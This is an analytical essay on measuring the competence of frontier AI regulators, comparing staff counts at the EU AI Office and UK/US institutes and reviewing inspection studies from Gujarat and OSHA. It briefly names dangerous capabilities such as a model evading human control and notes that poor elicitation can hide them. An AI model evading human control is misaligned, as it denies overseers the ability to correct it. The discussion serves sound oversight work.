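# Measuring the competence of frontier AI regulators rather than their size

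## What would a competent regulator of frontier AI be?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and answer questions without separate training for each task. Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to oversee the companies that make frontier models. Some are regulators, which have legal powers over developers. Others only test models or give advice, and are better called "oversight bodies".

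A frontier AI regulator's competence is its ability to reach sound decisions in time and carry them out, within the powers it has. Competence is harder to compare across regulators than staff, money or the number of rules, which can simply be counted.

### What the work involves

A regulator must first decide which models it oversees, and specialists have drawn the line in different places. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and that others can adapt to many uses) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) instead covers general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities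 of the most advanced ones. A model's relative capability is easier to establish than its danger, but a model is no safer once newer ones surpass it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model falls under the stricter duties for "systemic risk" if it reaches a defined level of capability or if the European Commission designates it (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Its provider must then, among other things, evaluate the model and assess its risks.

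Once a model is in scope, the overseers need to know what it can do and how well its safeguards hold, and the company holds most of that information. Anderljung and colleagues proposed obtaining it through reporting duties, audits, site visits and protection for whistleblowers. The overseers may also test the model themselves. Some abilities show only after a tester has found the right prompts, given the model tools or trained it a little further, which specialists call elicitation. A tester who does this badly can get a reassuring result from a dangerous model, and Schuett and colleagues think that developers have a large advantage here because their staff know which techniques work on their own models.

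A regulator also has to judge the developer's evidence. This may come as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When something goes wrong, someone has to investigate. The regulator also needs the means to make a developer change course, which can range from publishing the names of offenders, to fines, to keeping a model off the market.

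### Size, powers, capability and competence

Imagine that one country has an AI Authority with 400 staff, most of them lawyers, economists and inspectors. They have the legal power to demand any document, fine a developer and stop a release, but none of them can run a serious test of a model. Another country has an AI Institute with 40 staff, nearly all machine-learning engineers. They test models very well, but they can test only the models that developers choose to lend them, and their findings are not legally binding.

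The Authority is ten times the size of the Institute and has all the powers, but it lacks a capability that the Institute has. A capability is the ability to do one particular task. Suppose a developer sends both bodies the same long safety case. The Authority's lawyers can check that every required chapter is there, but they cannot tell whether the tests in it would have caught the danger, so if they approve the model, they are relying on the developer's word. The Institute's engineers may spot a weak test within a day, but because the Institute has no powers, they can only write a letter about it.

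By the definition above, the Institute is competent at its limited job, because the definition covers only what a body can do within its powers. That is fair to its engineers, but any assessment of competence should also state the body's powers, or readers will mistake it for an assessment of how well the country is protected. The Authority has the opposite problem, because it already has the power to stop a dangerous release but would not know which release to stop.

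The word "competence" can mislead in legal texts, where it often means authority over a matter. An office can acquire that authority by a vote, without hiring any engineers. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital legislation, uses this legal sense when it gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which the "exclusive competence" of the EU's AI Office became applicable.

Results are a separate matter, because a year without a serious AI accident in either country may be due to the public body, careful developers or luck.

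### From resources to outcomes

*Listening • Learning • Leading*, legal scholar Cary Coglianese's 2015 report for the energy regulator of Alberta, Canada, describes a regulator's work as a causal chain. The regulator's organisation shapes its actions, those actions change firms' behaviour, and that behaviour affects both safety and public trust. Here it helps to add resources at the start of the chain and to separate decisions from the activities that lead up to them.

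| Link in the chain | Example in frontier AI | What an assessor can measure there |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Staff, budget, computing power | Size: headcount, spending, spending as a share of GDP |
| Activities | Testing a model, reading a safety case | Size: number of tests. Process: skill of the testers, soundness of the method |
| Decisions | Accepting the safety case, ordering a fix, issuing a rule | Size: number of rules. Process: time taken, fit between evidence and verdict |
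| Conduct of firms | The developer repairs a safeguard before release | Intermediate outcome: compliance and other changes in conduct |
| Final outcomes | Less harm from AI systems | Outcome: incidents, injuries, losses |

A size measure is any count of resources or volume, so size measures appear in three rows. The number of rules is a size measure, even though each rule is a decision that may be wise or foolish. Process measures cover how a regulator is organised and how it works, including its procedures, skills and speed. Outcome measures cover the conditions in the world that the regulator exists to change. An intermediate outcome is a change in firms' conduct that should lead to the intended change in those conditions.

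A regulator can fail at any step in this chain. The Authority fails early because its money and staff never produce a sound test. The Institute gets as far as a finding, but then depends on the developer's goodwill to act on it. Measuring headcount would not reveal either problem.

Measures lower in the table are closer to what the public cares about but further from what the regulator controls. Coglianese gives the example of a regulator that is open about its rules and trains its staff to a high standard, but whose industry still has a disaster because the firms share control of the risk. Measures in the top rows have the opposite problem, since a ministry can double a budget by decree without necessarily improving anything. Competence can't be observed directly, so every entry in the right-hand column is at best a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. The closest proxies are probably in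 the middle rows, where skill is applied to decisions, but public bodies tend to publish least about these. People disagree about whether the bottom row can support a judgement at all.

### What an assessor has to choose

*Defining and Assessing Regulatory Excellence* (Coglianese, 2015), a discussion paper from the same project, sorts people's answers about what makes a regulator good into three groups. Some describe its characteristics as an organisation, such as being knowledgeable, honest and well-funded. Others describe its actions, such as directing enforcement at the biggest risks. A third group looks at outcomes, such as whether the problem shrank, at what cost, and who bore that cost. A regulator can meet one of these definitions and fail another. It can also meet only part of a single definition, as the Authority does by being well-funded but lacking knowledge where it matters.

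The final report kept the division, naming its parts traits, actions and outcomes. It also reduced hundreds of adjectives to three attributes that should be present in every part: integrity, engagement with the people whom decisions affect, and what Coglianese calls "stellar competence". He divides competence into analytical capability (finding and weighing the best evidence), instrumental capacity (a trained and funded staff with the right tools) and high performance, and Coglianese (2025) still used this division a decade later. But high performance means delivering public value, which is a result. One reason to keep results out of the definition is that if competence includes good results, competent regulators get good results by definition, and nobody can find out whether ability makes a difference.

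The scheme is based on four rounds of discussion with more than 150 participants, over 60 interviews and several reviews of existing research. This is solid evidence of what people want from a regulator, but weaker evidence that regulators with these attributes prevent more harm. Much of the discussion also concerned oil and gas, where the hazards are older and better known than those of AI.

Most of the work would remain even after people agreed on the attributes, and the discussion paper is most useful on this remaining work. An assessor needs a metric and a source of data for each attribute. For speed, the metric could be the number of days the Authority takes to answer a developer, or the share of new models on which it decided before release. The share is more informative, because a thirty-day response is quick for a model due in several months but useless for one released last week.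 The data could come from the regulator's own files, the developers or a panel of outside experts. These sources may give different pictures, and a regulator that measures itself has an obvious interest in the result.

The next question is how to weight the scores. Suppose the two countries merged their bodies, and the new one tested superbly but never enforced anything. An average of the two scores would place it in the middle, even though a failure at one step stops every step after it. This is an argument for requiring a minimum score at each step. Coglianese left the question open in the discussion paper. In the final report he took the stricter view that a regulator that falls short on any one of his nine "tenets" (three for each attribute) may be good but is not excellent. He was also sceptical of combining everything into a single number.

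Attribution means showing how much of an outcome the regulator caused, and experts disagree about whether regulators have to do this. Coglianese quotes Malcolm Sparrow, another scholar of regulation, as saying that agencies "should not feel obligated to prove causality". Coglianese himself argues that causal studies cost too much to run on everything, so the practical question is which effects to study and when.

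He separates this from responsibility, which can be just as awkward to judge. Critics have called the US Environmental Protection Agency's air-quality standards inefficient, but the statute forbids the agency to consider costs when it sets them. The definition of competence at the start of this section takes a regulator's powers as given, which implies that the agency should not be marked down for this. The same reasoning covers autonomy, the freedom of officials to decide how to carry out their mandate without detailed political direction. If a minister dictates the Authority's decisions, bad decisions are poor evidence that its staff are incompetent. The reasoning also covers state capacity, the ability of a government to carry out the policies it has chosen, since a regulator in a state that cannot pay or keep specialists has a handicap it did not create. Coglianese adds, rightly it seems,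 that a regulator that never asks for the money or authority it lacks may deserve some of the blame.

Grades need a cut-off, which can be a fixed threshold, a comparison with other regulators or an improvement over time. Comparison is difficult. In 2012 the predecessor of Alberta's regulator commissioned a review to compare the province's pipeline safety with that of other jurisdictions. The reviewers concluded that they could not compare the figures for leaks, because each jurisdiction had its own rules on which incidents companies must report. AI incidents are harder to define than pipeline leaks, so comparing them is unlikely to be easier. Coglianese also warns that the top-ranked regulator may only be better than a lot of mediocre ones. This is a particular concern for frontier AI, because the bodies overseeing it are few and all of them are young.

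All of these choices depend on who makes them. A developer, a finance ministry and a safety researcher could agree on every fact about the Authority and still grade it differently.

### Why expertise gets so much attention

Writers on frontier AI mention technical expertise more often than anything else a regulator needs. Anderljung and colleagues argued briefly that too little of it weakens enforcement and raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The developer knows far more about its model than any outsider, and officials who cannot check its claims must take its word on which risks are serious and which precautions are feasible. Their decisions then drift towards the company's view, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Enforcement suffers more directly, because officials will not use their powers if they cannot recognise a breach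 or prove one against the company's own experts. The imaginary Authority is vulnerable to both capture and weak enforcement.

The argument is stronger under the kind of regulation that Schuett and colleagues recommend. They think governments should begin with broad principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") and let each developer work out how to comply, because neither legislators nor regulators yet know enough to write detailed rules. Someone must then judge whether the developer's approach is good enough, and Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better placed to do this than to write the rules. This is plausible, because criticising a plan is usually easier than drawing one up, but officials who could not specify a good test for dangerous capabilities may also fail to notice a bad one. Schuett and colleagues seem aware of this, and they call for governments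 to build up regulatory capacity urgently so that regulators can judge a safety case, eventually without outside help. Coglianese sets a similar standard for regulators in general, who must have people in-house who can assess what the industry is doing but need not match its research.

None of this is a measurement. The claim about capture is inferred from regulation in other fields, and no regulator of frontier AI has existed long enough to test it. Some survey evidence suggests that the shortage is real in a neighbouring field. S&P Global, drawing on the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, reported that 54% of 148 financial supervisors worldwide said they had insufficient capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools and models. These supervisors were rating themselves, and they mostly oversee firms that use AI rather than firms that develop it. The figure also doesn't show whether the 54%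 supervised any worse than the rest.

Expertise does not prevent capture either. The people who know most about frontier models tend to work for the companies that build them, and a regulator that hires them may adopt the industry's outlook along with gaining their skill. Anderljung and colleagues list several safeguards that don't depend on expertise, including a waiting period before former officials may work for the firms they oversaw, rotation of posts within the regulator, and the involvement of a wide range of interest groups in rule-making. They add that regulation can strengthen the largest companies even when the regulator has all the expertise it needs.

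### The missing standard

As of October 2026, no agreed standard had come to light for how much expertise is enough for a regulator of frontier AI. Hospitals have accreditation, in which a profession has agreed on what to assess and where to set the pass mark. Coglianese thought in 2015 that regulators could in principle have the same.

The nearest thing to a standard for competent AI regulation is *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool*. A regulator can use it to set out what it needs at each stage of regulating AI, rate what it already has and discuss the gaps, at a choice of three levels of detail. This makes it useful for a regulator that wants to improve. Self-assessment is a weak basis for a standard, though, and especially so here, because officials who don't know enough to judge a safety case may also not know enough to see that they are judging it badly.

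In Britain, the Department for Business and Trade's *Core Regulatory Skills Framework* (2026) lists 20 skills for regulatory officials in every field, at four levels from "awareness" to "expert". Regulating emerging technologies is one of the 20, and resistance to capture comes under professional ethics. The framework is voluntary and describes individual officials, so a regulator could employ many people who meet it and still take a year to reach a decision. It is also deliberately general. At the lowest level an official need only recognise what emerging technologies are and why they are hard to regulate, and the department leaves each regulator to add the technical skills of its own field, which are the skills in question for frontier AI. The department also treats enforcement as a last resort and wants less "excessive risk aversion" from regulators. These priorities suit a business ministry,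 but someone worried mainly about catastrophic accidents might well reverse them.

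## What do staff numbers and budgets measure?

Researchers often start comparing states by their spending and headcount, because governments publish these figures every year. Journalists and campaigners now do the same with AI bodies. The method's weaknesses are easier to see in whole governments, because there are decades of data on them.

### Size measures for whole governments

The most familiar measure is public spending as a share of GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year. A government that spends €400 billion in an economy of €1,000 billion scores 40%. Dividing by GDP allows Denmark to be compared with India, but it also makes the score change with GDP. If GDP falls by a tenth and spending stays the same, the share rises to about 44%, even if the government hires no one. Much of the spending also goes on pensions and benefits, which need a reliable payment system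 but little judgement.

Public employment, as a number or as a share of all workers, is a closer measure of the people who do the work, but it depends heavily on what a country includes in its public sector. A state that employs its nurses looks far larger than one that pays private hospitals to employ them. In both countries, regulators are a tiny fraction of the total.

Researchers also count rules, either as laws, as pages or as words like "must" and "shall not". These counts give a long annex on label sizes more weight than a broad duty to make a product safe. They can also fall while the regulator's work grows. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), written for the European Parliament, summarises a package of amendments to the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The package would have removed companies' duty to make sure that their staff understand AI, along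 with some duties to register systems. It would also have given the EU's AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) the large new job of supervising AI systems built into the biggest online platforms and systems whose provider also made the underlying model.

Political scientists often prefer to measure state capacity by tax revenue as a share of GDP. In *What Is Governance?*, Fukuyama (2013) calls tax extraction the most commonly used measure and says it is worth taking seriously because collecting tax requires capacity and the money pays for whatever else the state does. The type of tax also matters, because taxes on income and wealth are much harder to collect than indirect taxes, such as those on sales. A country that raises 30% of GDP mostly from income tax has probably shown more capacity than one that raises the same share mostly from sales taxes.

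Fukuyama then raises three objections. First, the tax rate is partly a choice. The United States collected far more during the two world wars than it does in peacetime, so its peacetime rate reflects what Americans want from their government rather than the most it could collect. Second, poor administration or corruption can waste money, and results also depend on things like an organisation's culture. He cites Judith Tendler's work on a poor, under-resourced state in north-east Brazil that still governed very well. Third, many governments depend on oil, minerals or foreign aid. Their budgets can be large even if they could hardly tax anybody, so he suggests leaving resource income out of a measure of capacity based on taxation.

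The first two objections also apply to a regulator's budget, because a legislature chooses the amount and the regulator may spend it on the wrong people. The third applies only in part, since regulators don't fund themselves through taxation. But a budget may still be a poor measure of a body that uses outside resources, such as a national supercomputer or models that developers lend it for testing.

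### Scores that aim at capability

Some researchers have tried to measure ability more directly. Peter Evans and James Rauch asked experts on particular countries whether officials there got their jobs through examinations and qualifications or through connections, and whether they could expect a career. They then scored each country on the answers. The idea goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who described a modern bureaucracy as one that chooses its officials for their technical qualifications.

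Fukuyama would keep merit recruitment at the core of any measure of government quality, but he finds many problems with the existing evidence. Evans and Rauch covered only 30-odd countries and did not track them over time. In expert surveys generally, two experts can read the same question differently when nobody has settled what good government means. A bureaucracy can also recruit strictly on merit and still be very poor at getting things done. His most useful point for frontier AI is that saying a state hires on merit does not define merit or show whether officials' skills keep up with changes in technology. An official who came top in a demanding examination in 2015 would count as a merit hire but might know nothing about testing a language model.

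The World Bank's government effectiveness index covers far more countries. It combines other organisations' ratings of public services, the civil service and similar matters, drawn from surveys and expert assessments, into one score per country. Fukuyama complains that it is unclear how such combined scores relate to the qualities Weber described. He mocks a related index, on political stability and the absence of violence, on the grounds that North Korea presumably has little street crime. He also reports the political scientist Bo Rothstein's objection that the World Bank's indicators have policy preferences built into them, such as favouring more regulation over less. The larger problem for an AI regulator is that one score covers the whole government, including the tax office and the health ministry, so it can't isolate the performance of forty people who test models.

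A national average hides differences between agencies, which can be avoided by scoring each agency separately. Brazil, for example, is widely known to have a few federal agencies that are "islands of excellence" in a weaker state. Katherine Bersch, Sérgio Praça and Matthew Taylor therefore developed capacity measures for more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies, using personnel records such as officials' career tracks and length of service. This method doesn't require asking anyone for an opinion. But Fukuyama notes that the data did not cover state or municipal government, where much of the governing happens, and that few countries have similar data. Personnel records also show how long someone has been a specialist, but not whether they are good at the job.

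By contrast, Mark Richardson, Joshua Clinton and David Lewis surveyed US federal executives, who rated the skills of the workforce in agencies they knew. They then combined the ratings using a statistical model that allows for harsh and generous raters. People who work with an agency can notice things that no record contains, but they may also just repeat its reputation. A rating of general skill also would not show whether an agency is full of good lawyers or good engineers, which is the distinction that matters for a body like the imaginary AI Authority.

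None of these four scores measures headcount. An agency of 50 and an agency of 5,000 can have the same share of specialists or the same skill rating. The scores may still rise with size, because rich states can afford both more officials and better ones, so this needs to be checked with data for each score. Tendler's Brazilian state suggests that the link is weak at best.

Fukuyama would like capacity measures for every major agency or, failing that, for a set of functions that all governments perform. He also treats the education and professionalism of officials as a measure of capacity. His example is central banking, which he thinks improved enormously across the developing world between the debt crises of the 1980s and the early 21st century, partly because the banks hired more professional staff. Central banks are an encouraging comparison for AI bodies, which are also small and technical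 and compete for staff with firms that pay much better. But no one has yet published internationally comparable capacity scores for AI bodies, so the public argument about them is mostly about headcount.

### How many people work at the EU's AI Office?

The AI Office became a full regulator on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines. News reports that summer gave its size as 35, 36, 37, 38, 40, 71 and 145. Nearly all of these figures can be right, because the reports counted different groups of people.

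*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the clearest breakdown, which came from a Commission official. The office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 people in the team for regulation and compliance and 38 in the team for AI safety. The safety team, known inside the Commission as unit A3, checks how developers of the most advanced models manage dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

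Most of the smaller numbers are counts of that unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave it 36 people two days before Soares gave it 38, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* repeated Politico's figure of 37. Earlier, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reported a parliamentary answer in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, put the unit at over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) repeated the New York Times' figure of about 40. These differences don't matter much, since a few arrivals and departures would explain them, as would a decision to include or leave out trainees and staff on loan.

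The figure of 71 in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* covers the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together, and is one less than Soares's sum. The other half of the office works mostly outside these areas. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the other four units deal with excellence in AI and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life science. This work may be worthwhile, but nobody in those units is responsible for finding out whether a frontier model is dangerous.

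The "additional 38" caused the most confusion, partly because the safety unit already has 38 people. On the eve of enforcement, the news agency AP wrote that the EU "is now expanding" the office with 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies, which suggests that they were about to start. Soares describes the 38 posts as a proposal, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The European Commission's recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), fits her account. The Commission expects about 40 openings for contract staff during 2027, mainly in the two enforcement units, and reserves the right to postpone or cancel the hiring once the budget is known. The 38 posts and the 40 openings are very probably the same jobs, so adding them together would count them twice.

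*EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the office wanted another 53 people to take on centralised enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out AI systems under supervision. The increase from 72 to 110 is 15 posts short of that earlier plan. Those 15 may have been meant for the sandbox, or the Commission may have scaled down its request. The new staff will also have new work, supervising the platforms and integrated systems that the amendments moved to Brussels, so enforcement capacity for frontier models could grow by much less than the total number of staff, which rises by about half.

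*EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news report in Dagens PS, includes an estimate that over 150 people are needed but gives no method for it. Just before that, it credits the AI researcher Théophile Touzet with an estimate that about 35 people supervise the most powerful models. Soares quotes the same figure from Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the organisation SaferAI, as the number who "work on enforcement". The two Touzets may be one person whose first name was garbled, in which case the figure of 35 has only one source. That figure could also describe either of two units that are nearly the same size.

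Eight think tanks similarly asked for 160 people by 2030 in an open letter reported by AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Without a calculation behind it, such a demand shows only that people who want stronger enforcement think the present number is far too low. Even if we accept 150 as the requirement, whether the office has enough staff depends on who is counted.

| Who is in the count | People | Share of 150 | Source for the count |
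|---|---|---|---|
| The whole AI Office | 145 | 97% | Soares |
| Two enforcement units plus the posts proposed for 2027 | 110 | 73% | Sum of figures in Soares |
| Two enforcement units | 72 | 48% | Sum of figures in Soares |
| AI safety unit | 38 | 25% | Soares |

A Commission spokesperson could use the top row to show that the office is almost fully staffed, and a critic could use the bottom row to show that it has a quarter of the staff it needs. The fairest current count for frontier AI is probably between 38 and 72, because the safety unit can't run a case without lawyers, but the regulation and compliance unit is also responsible for the rest of the AI Act, including its rules on prohibited practices and high-risk systems.

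Even an accurate headcount leaves out what the staff can do. The European Commission wants to recruit technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals for 2027. It does not specify how many of the 40 openings are for each role, so the same notice could produce thirty engineers or thirty lawyers. A headcount also leaves out seniority, so a missing unit head counts as one vacancy among about forty. Unit A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, as tportal reports, and the head of the whole office ran it in the meantime.

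### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both formerly called AI Safety Institutes, are oversight bodies, not regulators. Europeans who want a bigger AI Office often compare it with the British institute. When the AI Office had about 85 staff, an opinion piece in European Business Review counted about 30 of them as working on the AI Act and compared them with more than 150 at the British institute. It concluded that the UK had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight.

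The factor of five comes from comparing the whole institute with only part of the AI Office. One argument for this is that the institute works only on advanced AI. But its 150 staff would include managers and support staff, and the factor drops below two when the whole AI Office is counted. The piece also notes, as a criticism of Brussels, that Britain had no law for the institute to implement. That is equally a reason to doubt that the two headcounts measure the same thing, since a tester in London and a case lawyer in Brussels each count as one.

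Budgets are also hard to compare. The commonly reported opening budgets are £100 million for the British institute and €46.5 million for the AI Office, so the institute appears to have more than twice as much money. But we can't work out annual spending on oversight from these sums without knowing how many years each had to cover and what share went on computing power and grants to outside researchers. The budgets and the figure of 150 staff are too old to rank the two bodies in October 2026. None of these figures covers CAISI, the American body, so we can't use them to compare it with the other two.

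The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* counts years of experience rather than staff. It reports that the British institute, less than three months after its foundation, had hired people with a combined total of over 50 years of technical work at frontier AI companies. It also reports that the American institute had in a similar time appointed the well-known researcher Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety, while the AI Office after more than 100 days had neither a head for its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. Years of experience are still a measure of size, and five people with ten years each give the same total as 25 people with two. But such experience has some connection with the job, so an assessor who can get only one number about an AI body's staff would learn more from this one than from total headcount.

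### Ratios of regulator to industry

Whether 38 staff are enough depends on what the regulator has to oversee, so it makes sense to compare its resources with the industry's. The usual comparison divides the regulator's budget by the developers' spending, but this is a poor measure because the ratio can change when the regulator's work does not. Suppose a regulator spends €50 million a year and the developers it oversees spend €50 billion, a ratio of 0.1%. If the developers double their total spending by building more data centres but release the same number of models, the ratio halves, even though the regulator has the same number of models to examine and the same budget.

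A better denominator would be what developers spend on testing and safeguarding the models that the regulator has to check. If a company spends €10 million testing a model and the regulator spends €1 million checking that work, the ratio is 10%. This might be plenty, since the regulator does not have to repeat every test. But companies seldom publish such figures, and a company could raise the ratio by spending less on testing.

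Staff per company is a simpler measure. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, on 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The two enforcement units have 72 people, or roughly two per company. However, only a few companies make the most advanced models. If there are five to ten of them, the safety unit has about four to eight people for each. Chloé Touzet told Soares that an office with so few people should concentrate on those providers. The ratio thus depends partly on the regulator's priorities, and a regulator that chooses them well can have more staff for each company it focuses on than its total headcount suggests.

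Pay may be the most telling comparison. Dagens PS attributes the AI Office's slow recruitment largely to rigid EU salaries, which compete poorly with what AI companies offer. If the salary of a good tester doubles and a regulator's budget doesn't change, the regulator can employ half as many good testers, or the same number of worse ones. Its budget and headcount could then stay the same while it lost the people it most needed.

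### What size does show

Headcount does set a ceiling on the work a body can do, and the ceiling is easy to estimate:

greatest number of cases a year = (staff × months each can give to cases) ÷ person-months per case

Suppose the safety unit's 38 people each spend six months a year assessing models and the rest on guidance, meetings and hiring. The unit then has 228 person-months a year for assessments. If a thorough assessment takes four people three months, or 12 person-months, the unit can finish at most 19 a year. If developers release 40 models a year that deserve such an assessment, more than half will not get one, however able the staff are. These inputs are invented, but a real regulator knows its own, and publishing them would inform the debate about staffing more than another round-number hiring target would.

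Better tools or more experienced testers might cut an assessment to eight person-months, which would raise the ceiling from 19 to 28. Outsiders also help, such as the scientific panel of 60 independent experts that Politis mentions, who support the Commission's supervision but appear in none of the staff counts. A body can also fall far below its ceiling, as the imaginary Authority does. Low staff numbers are therefore better evidence than high ones. A body with three testers certainly cannot examine forty models in depth, but having three hundred doesn't show that a body can.

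Staff numbers and budgets also indicate political commitment. A budget shows commitment because it reflects a government's choice to spend money. Tax rates are open to objection as a measure of capacity for the same reason, that they reflect a government's choices. A proposed budget is weak evidence of commitment, an adopted one is stronger, and a filled post is stronger still because someone is then at work. As of summer 2026, the AI Office's 38 extra posts had only been proposed. The contracts on offer run for one year and can be extended to six years in total, which is a modest commitment to people whom the Commission wants to attract from well-paid industry jobs.

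The office's history shows how long the last stage can take. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would employ more than 140 people, and the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) presented this as the staffing level from the day the office began work that June. A year after the launch, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* listed more than 100 experts. The staff reached 145 in July 2026, two years after the announcement, and half of them worked in units with no role in enforcement.

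## Does a larger regulator regulate better?

A regulator's headcount limits how much work it can do, but doesn't show whether that work prevents harm. Raw comparisons are misleading because regulators send most of their inspectors to the places that worry them most. Heavily inspected factories therefore tend to have many accidents, which can make it look as if inspectors cause them. The same problem arises in banking, according to slides from the New York Fed, part of the US central bank. Supervisors focus on large, complex or risky banks, so supervision can look as if it produces such banks.

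Comparing a large regulator with a small one has the same flaw, since a country may have built a large regulator because its industry was dangerous. Some economists have instead compared firms that got different amounts of attention from the same regulator for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the firms were. These comparisons don't test a regulator's size directly, but they show what extra inspections or hours achieve, and extra staff would supply both. No such study of an AI body had been found by October 2026, so the evidence comes from other fields.

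### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Officials there normally chose which plants to visit. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants' compliance with the pollution standards rose only slightly, much less than would be expected if the amount of inspection were what mattered.

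The researchers attribute this result to the extra visits going to the wrong plants. When officials chose where to go, they concentrated heavily on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. The extra visits were assigned at random, so they were likely to go to plants that officials had seen little reason to inspect. Consistent with this, the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections officials chose.

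In the experiment, the treated plants got more inspections, and officials had no say over where the extra ones went. To separate the effects of these two changes, Duflo and colleagues modeled a regulator that receives an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends its inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. They used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities and then simulated other ways of assigning inspections. In the simulations, inspections assigned by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

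Suppose an inspection removes one tonne of pollution if the plant is picked at random and three if officials choose it. A regulator that inspects 100 chosen plants removes 300 tonnes. If it also inspects 100 random plants, it removes 400, so doubling the inspections increases the benefit by only a third. Inspecting another 100 chosen plants instead would remove more, but probably less than another 300 tonnes, because officials will already have visited the plants where they expected to remove the most pollution.

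The threefold difference depends on the model's assumption that officials try to reduce pollution as much as they can. If officials took bribes or protected their friends, their choices could be worse than a lottery. The shortage of extreme violators among the random visits is firmer evidence because the researchers observed it directly. They also found that officials chose much better than chance even though the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted. They concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions, since better data would have improved the officials' choices without any more visits.

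### Random inspections that did work

Random safety inspections in California seem to have reduced both workplace injuries and their cost. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces that the safety regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were not inspected. All were in high-injury industries. After an inspection, injuries fell by just over 9% and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%, relative to the comparison group. They found no loss of jobs or sales.

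Despite the article's title, the comparison was not fully random. According to a US Department of Labor review with the same title, the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its names, so they found matching firms themselves. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip workplaces that the lottery had picked. The department therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

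Several differences could explain why random visits did more in California than in Gujarat. The California lottery covered only high-injury industries, so a randomly chosen workplace was quite likely to have hazards to fix. The comparison firms had also gone at least two years without an inspection, so the study compared a visit with no visit, whereas in Gujarat the extra visits came on top of existing ones. The type of harm may also matter, since injuries cost the employer money, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

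The federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also used lotteries, which allowed a larger and cleaner test. The same three researchers studied 13,251 workplaces with very high injury rates, with funding from Arnold Ventures, whose *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the study. Workplaces that OSHA picked by lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over the inspection year and the next three years. About a fifth of them were never inspected, and among those that were, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. Each inspection cost OSHA roughly $3,400, so it spent about $4,250 to prevent one serious injury, not counting what employers spent on repairs. But if inspections did nothing, chance would still produce a result this large about 7% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%, and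 Arnold Ventures called the evidence "highly suggestive" rather than strong.

The published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a higher estimate of 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The extra year explains little of the gap between this and the 4% estimate, because both imply about five serious injuries a year at a typical workplace. A more likely reason is that OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. The 4% estimate doesn't adjust for these later inspections, so it understates how much inspections reduce injuries. The researchers tried to correct for this in a working paper.

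Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used the same OSHA programme but a different method. OSHA put workplaces on its main inspection list if their injury rate exceeded a cut-off. Workplaces just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly alike, except that those above it were about 23 percentage points more likely to get an inspection. Li and Singleton divided the difference in later injury rates by this difference in inspections:

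effect of an inspection = (injury rate just above the cut-off − injury rate just below it) ÷ (share inspected just above − share inspected just below)

Li and Singleton found that injury cases fell by about 1.8 per 100 full-time workers, or 20%, in the calendar year after the inspection period. The effect was clearest in manufacturing, and they found none in later years. An earlier report by Summit Consulting applied the same method to data from 2007 alone and found no significant effect, and Li and Singleton got the same result when they limited their sample to that year. Employers report their own injuries, so some may have reported fewer, although Li and Singleton give several reasons to doubt this.

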